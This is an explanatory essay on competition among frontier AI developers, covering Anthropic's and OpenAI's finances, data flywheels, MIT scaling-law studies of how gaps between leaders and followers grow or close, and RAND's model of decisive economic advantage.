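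A market tips when a small advantage grows until one company has nearly all the customers. The markets for many online platforms of the early 2000s tipped after years in which many companies entered and lost money. The market for frontier models has some of the same features, including high fixed costs and users who are slow to switch. But ChatGPT users gain little when other people join, unlike users of a social network. Korinek and Vipra add that the best model can help its owner build the next one, an advantage the platforms lacked.

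They also worry about vertical integration, in which one company controls several stages of production. Google designs AI chips, runs a cloud service, trains the Gemini models and builds them into Gmail. Such a company doesn't have to pay a supplier's profit margin at each stage, so it may charge lower prices. It can also deny its rivals chips, data or access to customers.

### From fourteen rivals to two leaders

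When Korinek and Vipra wrote their first draft in September 2023, GPT-4 was far ahead of other models. By October 2024, they counted 14 companies with models better than the original GPT-4. On Chatbot Arena, people could be expected to prefer the top model's answer to the second model's only 52% of the time, and to the fifth model's 57% of the time. Elon Musk's xAI reached third place 17 months after its founding. Many observers thought that prices barely covered the cost of running the models. Economists call the extreme case Bertrand competition, where companies with nearly identical products undercut one another until none makes a profit.

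Anthropic and OpenAI stand out for their revenue. Anthropic's was running at about $81 billion a year at the end of October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). OpenAI's was about $50 billion in September, according to Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap*, though the two companies calculate the figure differently. Their combined figure at the start of the year was $30 billion.

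The fall from fourteen to two exaggerates the change, because the fourteen companies had only passed a model that was 18 months old. Many companies could do the same today. The two leaders also have only slightly more than half of sales. In August, You and Bye put the leaders' combined revenue at a rate of $105 billion a year, in a market that the research firm Exponential View estimated at almost $200 billion. At the end of 2023, OpenAI and Microsoft together had a 69% share, and both relied on GPT-4.

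Smaller developers have had more trouble. In 2024, Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection AI and paid the company $650 million for a license. Amazon and Google made similar deals with Adept and Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra think the rising cost of frontier models played an important part in all three.

### Whether a model pays for its successor

Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026), in *Can AI companies become profitable?*, estimated whether GPT-5 paid for itself. During its four months as OpenAI's main model, from August to December 2025, the company took in about $6 billion and spent about $4 billion running its models. Salaries, marketing and administration used up nearly all of the remaining $2 billion. In the four months before GPT-5's release, OpenAI had spent about $5 billion on research and development. Even without counting salaries, marketing and administration, GPT-5 would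 have needed ten months to earn that much, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken it within three. The calculation is rough because some of the research also went into later models.

Amodei has argued that each model pays for itself, and that companies lose money only because the next one costs so much more. This argument assumes, as Dubach sets out in *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls*, that a model earns about twice what it cost to train and that its successor costs ten times as much. A $1 billion model would then bring in $2 billion while the company spent $10 billion on the next one, and investors would have to supply the other $8 billion.

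Anthropic's sales now come much closer to covering its costs. In October 2026 it published its prospectus, the document a company must issue before it sells shares to the public. The table is based on figures from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.2 billion | $16.3 billion |
| Cost of serving customers | $1.0 billion | $2.4 billion |
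| Compute for training, research and internal use (at least) | $1.2 billion | $5.9 billion |
| Revenue left after serving customers | 12% | 85% |

Anthropic made its first operating profit, of close to $1 billion, between April and June 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. By the end of June, it had raised $141 billion and still had about $131 billion of it, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, which means it had used only about $10 billion of investors' money. Its revenue since the start of 2025 was about $21 billion, so customers had paid for considerably more of its work than investors had.

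Customers are not yet paying enough for what Anthropic plans to do next. It has committed to about $901 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, and expects $452 billion of that to fall due by the end of 2030, or roughly $110 billion a year. At October's rate, its revenue would cover about three quarters of that yearly amount and leave nothing for salaries. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* reports that the company is targeting $190 billion to $200 billion in revenue for 2028. If it meets that target, it could afford the payments.

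Until then, investors can make up the difference. Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November and raised more than $107 billion, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). That is about three times its revenue in the year to September. Of the total, $26 billion came from Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and four other technology companies, several of which sell chips or computing to Anthropic. A lead therefore helps to pay for the next one both through sales and by persuading investors that much larger sales will follow.

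In the third quarter of 2026, models less than six months old brought in over 80% of Anthropic's revenue, according to OnlyCFO's *Anthropic’s S-1*. The 85% in the table looks better than it is because Anthropic counts the cost of developing those models separately. If half of its research spending counted as a cost of serving customers, the figure would be about 55%. Anthropic has also signed computing contracts that last up to ten years, although its models sell well for perhaps six months. If it falls behind, it will still have to pay for most of that computing.

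It is harder to tell how quickly falling behind would hurt sales. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reported that Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth slowed from 145% to 45% in the third quarter. thezvi attributes this mainly to a period when Anthropic's models were weaker relative to competitors' models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, but Astra came out only in September, the last month of the quarter. Anthropic's revenue still grew by almost half in three months, so a company can do very well for a while without a clear lead.

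### The cost of entry

A newcomer would now need far more money than xAI did. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a one-gigawatt AI data center costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to run. By comparison, the hardware for GPT-4's training run cost about $800 million. A newcomer could rent computing instead, but it would have to bid against the leaders. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

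The largest technology companies can pay such sums from their existing businesses. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on capital investments in 2025, Tom's Hardware reported. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026) lists plans that total as much as $740 billion for 2026, although not all of it is for AI. But heavy spending alone does not guarantee a lead. Meta plans to invest up to $145 billion this year, and its best model is still behind Anthropic's.

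The cloud companies also have power over the leading developers, as Korinek and Vipra feared. In 2025, Anthropic made 47% of its sales through Amazon's and Google's cloud services, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). The two companies kept about 16 cents of every dollar. They also own shares in Anthropic, supply its computing power and sell AI models that compete with Claude.

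SpaceXAI, which trains its own models, has agreed to rent chips to Anthropic for about $3.1 billion a month once it has delivered them all. That is almost as much as Anthropic spent each month on all its computing in the third quarter. From early 2027, either company can end the deal with 90 days' notice, Tom's Hardware reports. A competitor could then take back a large part of Anthropic's computing power if it had a better use for it. The risk to Anthropic is limited because it also buys from many other suppliers, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and most of its other large contracts are hard to cancel.

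### Falling prices and easy switching

The fall in the price of GPT-4-level performance was part of a general pattern. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. An earlier study, *The Price of Progress* (2025), estimated a 5- to 10-fold annual fall. Both figures measure the cost of running a model, not training it. If prices fell 13-fold in a year, a company that earned $1 billion from a model this year would have to sell 13 times as much of the same work next year to earn the same amount.

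Competition has pushed prices down too. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Reportedly Surpasses $40B Revenue Run Rate* reports that OpenAI cut the prices of some models to compete with Anthropic and cheap foreign developers. OpenAI made one fivefold cut in July 2026. Anthropic lowered the price of its Opus models by 20% in September, and Moonshot sells Kimi K3.1 Pro for half the price of Claude Opus 5.5.

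Open-weight models are taking over a large amount of cheap work, while the leaders keep the work for which customers will pay more. According to data from Vercel, a platform for software developers, open models handled more than half of the text on the platform in August, up from 13% in April. But customers still spent nearly two thirds of their money on Anthropic's models, Yeni Şafak reported. By these figures, they paid at least about twice as much per token for Claude as for the open models.

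Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* (2026) argued in March that AI companies were selling below cost to win customers, as Amazon once did, and would have to raise prices when investors wanted profits. Anthropic's later figures don't fit this well, since it kept 85 cents of every dollar after serving costs and then cut its prices. Its margin was also far above those of 2024, when prices in the market barely covered costs. The margin was most likely high because few other models could do the same work and because Anthropic had more demand than its computing power could meet. If the second reason matters most, the margin will shrink as new data centers open.

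Lower prices do not necessarily reduce revenue. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, argue that when tokens become cheaper, companies redesign their software to use many more of them. For example, a company might replace a chatbot that answers once with an agent that plans, tries several approaches and checks its own work. In their model, total spending on AI rises as the price falls.

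Researchers and analysts disagree about how easily customers can leave. Muppidi and Hirsch (2026), in *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement*, note that many of Anthropic's customers have no long-term contract and that five customers provide about a quarter of its revenue. By contrast, PitchBook's investment analysts think in *Anthropic* (2026) that although a lead on benchmarks loses half its value in 6 to 12 months, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is so deeply built into companies' systems that changing the model would not dislodge it. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026) cites a finding that closed models had about 80% of usage and 96% of revenue, and attributes this to switching costs.

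Those shares could also reflect better models, so they are weak evidence of lock-in. OpenAI earned nearly three times as much as Anthropic in 2025, but Anthropic was ahead by the autumn of 2026, which is better evidence that customers can move. Much of Anthropic's growth came from new spending, though. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* reports that Anthropic's existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier. Overtaking a rival is easier in a market growing this fast, because a newcomer can grow without taking anyone's existing customers. Lock-in might matter more once growth slows.

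### Whether user data gives the leader an advantage

Another argument for tipping is that a better model attracts more users, whose questions and corrections provide data for improving it, and the improved model then attracts still more. If this "data flywheel" is strong, the most popular developer should extend its lead even over rivals with equally good researchers and as many chips.

Zhang and Zhang find that whether one company takes over the market depends on how fast companies learn from new data compared with how fast old data loses value. If learning is slow by comparison, companies that start out equal stay roughly equal, but above a certain threshold, any small advantage grows until one company has the market. Their simulation behaved the same way, but it used the same assumptions as their theory, so it does not show which side of the threshold the real market is on.

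The economist Joshua Gans, whose work Korinek and Vipra discuss, showed that a flywheel can even help the company that is behind if the usefulness of additional data falls quickly enough. Suppose a model improves by the same amount each time its developer's data doubles, and the leader has a billion conversations while the follower has 100 million. If each collects 100 million more, the follower's data doubles while the leader's grows by only a tenth, so the follower's model improves about seven times as much. If the leader has ten times as many users and collects a billion more, both double their data and the gap stays the same. The gap would grow only if data lost its usefulness more slowly than this or the leader's share of users kept rising.

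Little direct evidence shows which case is closest to reality. Korinek and Vipra say that user data is not the main source of improvement, but they do not measure its effect. The best indirect evidence is that the company with the most users has not pulled away from its competitors. ChatGPT had around 900 million weekly users in late 2025, yet Gemini 3 Pro arguably overtook GPT-5 that November. Anthropic caught up with OpenAI although it earned only $789 million from subscriptions in 2025. DeepSeek's R1-Zero learned to reason by training on problems with checkable answers, without any users' conversations.

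This evidence is mostly about chatbots. A long session with a coding agent may be more useful for training than a chat, because it shows whether the code worked and where a person stepped in. Anthropic's success with programmers could then be an early sign of a flywheel, in which customers' use improves the models and better models attract more customers. That success could just as easily come from better training methods, and outsiders cannot tell which without knowing how much the company trains on its customers' sessions.

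User data could also help a company keep its customers, even if the data didn't improve its model for everyone. Sevilla and colleagues suggest that models that keep learning from experience could make it harder for customers to switch. A hospital that had used one company's model for two years might have to spend months teaching its procedures to a rival's model, even if the rival's model was more capable.

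### Why first place changes hands but the group stays the same

On 9 November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on Epoch AI's capability index. The previous record was 169, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. At the usual pace of 14 points a year, five points is about four months of progress. On 17 November, eight days after Fable's release, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra was roughly level with it.

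OpenAI seemed to do four months of research in eight days because the release dates happened to fall close together, but it had been working on GPT-6.2 Astra for much longer. Which company is first on a given day therefore depends partly on which released a model most recently. Models that tie on the index can still differ in usefulness. Hong found that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 17 points lower than Fable 5.2 on tasks from Epoch AI's own work.

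The leading group can stay the same even if no company stays in first place for long. In an invented example, companies A and B each release a model every six months, three months apart, and each new model beats the other company's latest by 3.5 points. Company C is always half a year behind the best model.

| | January | April | July | October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's best model | **100** | 100 | **107** | 107 |
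| B's best model | 96.5 | **103.5** | 103.5 | **110.5** |
| C's best model | 93 | 96.5 | 100 | 103.5 |

First place changes every three months, and C is never first. In July, C reaches the score that A had in January, but by then A has reached 107. A and B can keep trading the lead for years if each earns or raises enough to pay for its next model. C has little to offer customers except a lower price, so it has less money to spend on catching up.

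Competition for first place can keep the number of frontier AI companies small. Zhang and Zhang describe how one company's progress reduces the value of its rivals' models, because customers care about which model is better. Each company has to keep investing just to hold its position, and those that cannot afford to do so drop out. By this reasoning, intense competition between Anthropic and OpenAI makes frontier models more expensive for other companies to develop.

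The group's membership is less certain than in the example. Google has its own chips and a very profitable business, and it could return to first place with one good model. A newcomer with a much cheaper training method could also join, though the leaders would probably copy the method and use it with more computing power.

If several companies share a lasting lead, each has less power than a monopolist would. A bank that dislikes Anthropic's terms can go to OpenAI, so Anthropic is less able to dictate them. The bank has less choice if both companies want the same thing, such as higher prices, or if both refuse to sell it their best models.

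## Small and large training budgets: the MIT studies

A developer with few customers has less to spend on its next model than Anthropic or OpenAI, but each dollar buys more every year because chips and methods keep improving. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) have written three studies on whether these improvements are enough for such a developer to catch up with a rival that keeps raising its budget. Two are mainly mathematical, and one uses data on 809 models.

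### What cheaper training does for each side

Pilz, Heim and Brown described the problem in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), before the MIT researchers measured it. Training a program to label photographs with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Someone with $5 could therefore do what had cost more than $1,000 four years earlier, which the paper calls the access effect. But someone with $1,000 could train a better program than before, which it calls the performance effect.

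If everyone shares the improvements equally, the biggest spender reaches each new ability first, and has usually developed more advanced ones by the time smaller spenders reach it. In practice, the biggest spenders also raise their budgets faster, design some of their own chips and keep some of their methods secret, so their lead may grow.

Smaller spenders can catch up where performance has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, which left the leaders almost nothing to gain. But in contests such as financial trading or lawsuits, a slight advantage can win most of the reward. Pilz and colleagues drew their curves only as illustrations, so the curves can't be used to estimate how large the gaps would get or how long they would last.

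### Why a fixed budget might be enough

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) calculates how a developer who spends $1,000 on every model would fare against a leader who multiplies its spending by 3.6 each year. It measures performance by loss, which is how badly a model predicts text. If a model gives probability p to the token that comes next, its loss on that token is −ln p, which is 0.69 for a probability of 50% and 0.11 for 90%. The model's overall loss is the average over many tokens.

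Loss falls with effective compute C according to a scaling law:

L(C) = A × C^(−α) + L₀

L₀ is the loss that no model can avoid, because text is partly unpredictable. The first term is the avoidable loss, and α sets how fast it shrinks as compute grows. Gundlach and colleagues used A = 1,070, α = 0.155 and L₀ = 1.7. With this α, each tenfold increase in compute removes 30% of the remaining avoidable loss, so each increase lowers the loss by less than the one before.

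Suppose that both developers start with effective compute C₀. Better chips and methods multiply it by s each year for both, and the leader's growing budget multiplies its own by a further g. After t years the gap in loss is:

gap = A × (s^t × C₀)^(−α) − A × ((s × g)^t × C₀)^(−α)

The gap starts at zero, rises to a peak and then shrinks towards zero again. The peak comes after this many years:

t = ln(ln(s × g) / ln s) / (α × ln g)

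Gundlach and colleagues assumed that chips improve 1.4-fold a year and methods 2.8-fold, which makes s about 3.9. The gap then peaks after 3.3 years. After that, the leader has so little avoidable loss left that the follower reduces its own by more each year than the leader does. The timing depends heavily on α. With an older estimate of 0.057, the peak comes after about ten years.

A small gap in loss makes two models hard to tell apart. By the MIT formula, if the gap is 0.1, an ideal observer would need about 27 tokens of ordinary text to be 95% sure which model predicts better. If the gap is 0.01, the observer would need about 265.

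The MIT evidence from real models was mixed. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, models that cost $0.50 to $1 per million tokens to use had been catching up with the best models at any price. But open-weight models of a fixed size, the closest stand-in for a fixed training budget, seemed to be staying as far behind or falling further back. The cheap models are also weaker evidence about small training budgets, since a large company may have paid to train them.

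Gundlach and colleagues also doubted that loss measures everything important. Few tokens in ordinary text depend on arithmetic, for example, so a model that has learned arithmetic may have only a slightly lower loss than one that hasn't. Reinforcement learning can also teach a model skills that human text does not contain.

### Gaps that close and gaps that stay open

A year later, the same three researchers and two colleagues revised the argument. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, show that whether the follower catches up depends on how one measures performance. They consider any measure P(C) that changes smoothly with effective compute and never falls as compute rises. The gap closes if, for any two yearly growth rates b > a > 1,

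P(b^t × C₀) − P(a^t × C₀) → 0 as t → ∞

Their first theorem is that the gap closes on every measure with an upper limit, such as a test score that cannot exceed 100%. Both developers' compute grows without end, so both scores approach the same limit and the difference between them shrinks towards zero, however fast the leader's budget grows.

The second theorem covers measures with no upper limit. If such a measure grows in a reasonably regular way, the gap closes only if the measure grows more slowly than log log C. That function grows extremely slowly, rising by a fixed amount each time the number of digits in C roughly doubles, for instance from 10^12 to 10^24 and then to 10^48.

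The boundary is at log log C because, on that measure, the gap between a leader and a follower stays constant when both increase their compute exponentially. If the leader's compute grows 24-fold a year and the follower's 8-fold, log C ends up about 1.5 times as large for the leader as for the follower. Taking the logarithm again turns that constant ratio into a constant difference. On a measure that grows faster than log log C, the leader keeps an advantage forever.

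A follower can catch up with the leader on one measure of a skill but stay behind on another measure of the same skill. Suppose a model makes a mistake on a fraction ε of the steps in a task, and one mistake ruins the task. The longest task it can finish half the time has about 0.69/ε steps, which is 69 steps if ε is 1% and about 139 if ε is 0.5%. The follower catches up on the share of correct steps because that share cannot exceed 100%, but the leader stays ahead on the length of task, which has no limit.

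### A worked example

Suppose that shared progress multiplies everyone's effective compute by 8 each year, the leader's rising budget multiplies the leader's compute by a further 3, and α is 0.15. In the table, avoidable loss is scaled so that both developers start at 100. The figures in the last column hold if the error rate per step falls in proportion to the avoidable loss.

| Years | Follower's avoidable loss | Leader's avoidable loss | Gap | Leader's task length, as a multiple of the follower's |
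|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 73 | 62 | 11 | 1.2 |
| 2.6 | 44 | 29 | 15 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 21 | 9 | 12 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 4.4 | 0.9 | 3.6 | 5.2 |
| 20 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 27 |

The gap in loss peaks after about 2.6 years and has halved by year seven, but the ratio of the leader's task length to the follower's grows by 3^0.15, or 18%, every year. If both models started with a 10% error rate per step, after ten years the follower would get 99.56% of steps right and the leader 99.92%. On a task of 1,000 steps, the leader would then succeed 43% of the time and the follower 1%.

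The follower's lag in time also grows. After ten years, the follower has only reached the level the leader had at six and a half years, so it falls about four months further behind each year. The gap in loss still shrinks, because the leader's later improvements barely change the loss.

The 18% is probably too low, because real task lengths have grown much faster than the loss formula implies. METR found that the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a person would need, was doubling about every seven months. Fogelson and colleagues also used this trend to compare a leader with a follower that had stuck to GPT-4's training budget. The leader's tasks would be about 200 times as long as the follower's ten years after GPT-4, with the ratio growing by about 70% a year. The follower would still succeed at about 97% of one-hour tasks, against nearly 100% for the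 leader. Fogelson and colleagues call their results stylized estimates, not forecasts.

At the same growth rates, a developer that had kept to GPT-4's training budget since March 2023 would now be about 20 months behind the frontier. The best open-weight developers are only about six months behind, so cheaper training alone cannot explain their progress. They have also raised their budgets and learned from the leaders. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American ones.

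Both theorems hold even if the leader has secret methods, provided that some progress is shared, but secrecy makes the gap take much longer to shrink. Suppose the leader's effective compute grows 24-fold a year, but only 2-fold of that is shared. The gap in loss then peaks after about four years, at 51 instead of 15, and doesn't halve until about year 13.

### Which measure matters for which kind of power

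A measure with an upper limit suits jobs where, past some point, a better model adds little. If a hospital needs transcripts of its appointments, a model that gets 99.9% of the words right is hardly worth more than one that gets 99.5%. The leading developer can charge a high price only until cheaper models are good enough, and after that it has little power over the hospital.

Many dangerous abilities work in the same way. Fogelson and colleagues cite reproducing a known software flaw and guiding a novice through the main steps of making a weapon. Once a model can do such a task reliably, further improvement adds much less to the danger. As long as a rival's effective compute keeps growing, restrictions on its compute, such as the American chip controls, can delay the ability but not prevent it.

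Task length is the better measure when the leader can do work that others cannot do at all, such as running a year-long research project or designing a new weapon. A company that can sell such work has a reason to keep spending, and a state that controls it has a lasting advantage over other states. A model can therefore give its owner a great deal of power over rival laboratories even if it gives little over hospitals.

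In contests, the leader can keep a lasting advantage even when the ability involved has an upper limit. Any cheap phone can now beat the world chess champion, so a better chess program gives no advantage against people, but it still helps against other programs. Suppose playing strength grew in the same way as task length in the worked example, starting at the level of a human player who never improves. After ten years, the follower's program would beat the human in 96% of games, and the leader's program would do so in 99%. But the leader's program would beat the follower's in 84% of games. This advantage would eventually stop growing if both programs approached perfect play.

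If only first place counts, even a tiny advantage can be enough. A government that gives its whole contract to the model with the highest test score will always choose the leader, even when the scores are almost equal. But if the scores vary randomly from day to day, a developer that is slightly behind will win nearly half the time. The theorems do not cover such contests, because the reward depends on both developers' performance.

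Hacking can belong to either group. A follower will eventually find every flaw that Alder, the imaginary company from the beginning, can find in today's banking software. But if the banks keep using Alder's newest model to repair their software, the follower has to find flaws that a better model missed. Fogelson and colleagues add that attack and defence may depend on different skills, so a lead in one does not guarantee a lead in the other.

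### What 809 models show about compute and technique

The calculations above assume that the leader gains its advantage by buying more compute. It might instead have better methods that nobody else knows. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate the two using models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They took each model's score on MMLU-Pro, adjusted it for guessing, and estimated this equation:

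ln(score / (1 − score)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(training compute) + period + developer + remainder

The left side is the log-odds of a correct answer. Ten times as much compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, which would raise a score of 50% to 69%, or a score of 90% to 95%. The period term captures progress that all developers share, and the developer term captures what one company does better than others. The remainder is specific to each model.

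The researchers compared the best model at the start of their data, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the best at the end, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. They also compared an early small model with a later one, both of which scored a little above 15%. The table shows how much each term added to the log-odds. The totals differ slightly from the sums because of rounding.

| | Best models: 30% to 85% | Smallest models to reach 15% |
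|---|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer's own technique | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Specific to the model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |

By this method, compute accounts for 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier. GPT-4.5 used about 5,000 times as much compute as Llama 2 70B, while shared progress over the period was equivalent to only a 7.5-fold increase in compute. Mertens and colleagues conclude that no company or country is likely to stay ahead without better access to compute.

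Technique mattered far more for small models. The later of the two small models needed a fiftieth of the compute of the earlier one. Some developers got up to 61 times as much out of each operation as small, little-known developers did. The factor was 60.5 for Microsoft and 2.3 for DeepSeek. Efficiency varied widely even within a company, with a 41-fold difference between models near the top and bottom of the range.

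Some of the 61-fold difference may come from distillation, in which a small model is trained on the answers of a large "teacher" model. Mertens and colleagues count a good teacher as part of a developer's technique but leave out the compute used to train it, which makes the small model look extremely efficient.

The results are least informative about the companies at the frontier. The estimates for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are so imprecise that the true advantage of each over small developers could be zero or very large. These companies keep their training compute secret, so Mertens and colleagues used estimates of it from an independent website. They again found that compute was the main factor when they left out the models with estimated compute, but this excluded much of the frontier.

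The study also relies mainly on one benchmark, though a mathematics test gave similar results. The main analysis leaves out reasoning models such as o1 because the data do not include the compute they use while reasoning. When the researchers added ten of these models, compute explained less of the progress at the frontier but was still the largest factor. The data end two months after DeepSeek released R1, so they cover almost none of the period in which reinforcement learning drove progress.

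### Kaplan's statement

On 4 December 2026, Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress had been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. He disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. The MIT data include an estimate of about 4 × 10^27 operations for GPT-4.5, a model from early 2025, which is at least 40 times as many.

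According to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, Kaplan's colleague Sam McCandlish said that outsiders generally overestimate how much compute Anthropic uses for training. He also said that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors. If that is right, Anthropic has the kind of private technique that Mertens and colleagues found to be unimportant at the frontier. But he acknowledged that Anthropic cannot see other developers' training data, so the comparison is partly a guess.

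"Most" also leaves room for exceptions. In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) read the figure as bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters. Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic's biggest models, Mythos and Fable, could still have used more than 10^26 operations.

Kaplan also compared models' pretraining loss with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The figures for OpenAI's models come from IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

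| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 predict text almost equally well, but o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o, or about a year and a half of progress at 14 points a year. To explain the gap, Kaplan argues that reinforcement learning can raise a model's capability without changing its pretraining loss. GPT-4.5, the top model in the MIT data, has the lowest loss of the four but scores well below o3.

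This weakens the argument of Gundlach and colleagues, who had warned that reinforcement learning might not fit their model. A follower whose models match the leader's on loss may still be far behind in what those models can do.

Loss has also stopped following a smooth curve. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that, in data OpenAI published on 13 of its models, loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. The scaling law implies that loss falls more slowly each year when effective compute grows steadily, so either OpenAI's effective compute has started growing much faster or its new methods have changed the scaling law. If competitors don't share in the improvement, the gap in loss could be growing again.

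### How far the two accounts agree

Kaplan is partly describing something different from Mertens and colleagues. The MIT data end in March 2025 and leave out reasoning models, whereas Kaplan includes 2026 and the gains from reinforcement learning. Compute could have driven most of the progress up to GPT-4.5, and methods could have driven most of it since then.

The MIT figure may also be too high because the data behind it are uncertain. If the compute estimate for GPT-4.5 were ten times too large, the contribution of compute would fall from 2.9 to 2.1, though it would still be the largest factor. GPT-4.5's unexplained shortfall would shrink from 1.3 to 0.5, making the model look less inefficient.

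Another difficulty is that some methods work better with more compute. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. A new model design might make training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10^20 operations but 4 times as efficient in a run of 10^25. Fogelson and colleagues cite earlier work by Gundlach and others, who found that much of the measured algorithmic progress has come from such methods.

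The large gain from such methods requires both compute and technique, so it makes little sense to credit only one of them. The equation Mertens and colleagues estimated would attribute much of the extra gain to compute, because that gain appears mainly in the largest models. They found no significant change in the effect of compute over time, but a method that large models already used at the start of the data would not show up as a change.

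Methods that depend on scale also favour the leader, even when everyone knows them. In Davidson's example, publishing the design would multiply the large developer's effective compute by 4 and the small one's by 1.1, making the ratio between them 3.6 times as large. In the model of Fogelson and colleagues, this advantage has the same effect as faster growth in the leader's budget, so gaps on measures with an upper limit still close, but later.

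Counting the compute used for research also brings the two accounts closer together. A training run of 10^26 operations would take about 70 million chip-hours on H100s running at 40% of their top speed, which would cost about $140 million at $2 an hour. Anthropic spent about 70 times as much on compute in the third quarter of 2026, partly on experiments that produce better methods. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* finds that the company's spending is growing faster than OpenAI's, which triples each year. Kaplan himself calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

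A developer with little compute would then fall behind mainly because it can run fewer experiments, not because it cannot afford the final run. This makes the leader's methods much more valuable to a thief. If performance at the frontier depended almost entirely on the size of the final run, a company with a small budget would gain little from learning Anthropic's methods. If fewer than 10^26 operations are enough, Moonshot could probably afford to use those methods. It would still need the chips, because a run of 10^26 operations would take more than ten years on 750 H100s, the most a data center can now provide to a Chinese company without an American license.

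## RAND's simulation of leads that grow or fade

The MIT studies fix in advance how fast the leader's budget grows. In practice, the lead itself can make the budget grow, because better AI brings in money for more chips. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the American research organization RAND, models this effect for two whole economies, a leader and a follower, in a world where AI can do any job a person can.

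An economy has a decisive economic advantage if internal feedback makes its initial lead grow and the follower has no realistic way to restore the balance in time. Sytsma adapted the term from Bostrom's "decisive strategic advantage", but Sytsma's version covers only income. A country with a decisive economic advantage would have far more resources than its rival, but that does not mean it could or would dominate that rival.

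Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) points out that if two economies grow at the same steady rate, however fast, the larger one stays the same number of times bigger. That ratio increases if growth speeds up as an economy gets larger. Suppose each economy's growth rate is proportional to its size, and the leader starts twice as large as the follower. By the time the leader has doubled, the follower has grown by only a third, so the leader is three times as large as the follower.

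### The equations

Sytsma's model tracks five gaps between the leader and the follower:

- T, technology: how productive each unit of human or AI labour is.
- D, deployment: how much AI labour the economy uses alongside its people.
- H, hardware: how much AI the economy has the chips, data centers and power to run.
- K, capital: how many factories, machines and other assets there are per person.
- Y, income per person.

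Each gap is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the leader's level to the follower's. A gap of 0 means the two are equal, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means it has a hundred times as much. Doubling a gap squares the ratio, so a twofold lead becomes fourfold.

The equations, with simpler letters than the original's, are:

Y = 0.3 × K + 0.7 × (T + D)

yearly change in T = φ + λT × T + β × (the smaller of D and H)

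yearly change in D = ξ + ρ × T + λD × D − τ × (D − H, if D is larger)

yearly change in H = ψ + μ × Y + λH × H

Capital follows one of two rules. If investors respond at once, K always equals Y, and the income gap is T + D. If they respond slowly, K closes 7% to 12% of its distance from Y each year.

| Symbol | Meaning | Range |
|---|---|---|
| φ, ξ, ψ | The leader's temporary head start in technology, deployment and hardware | 0 to 1 |
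| λT | How fast a technology gap shrinks (if negative) or grows (if positive) by itself | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| λD | How fast a deployment gap shrinks by itself | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λH | How fast a hardware gap shrinks by itself | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | How much wider use of AI improves the technology | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | How much better technology widens the use of AI | 0 to 1 |
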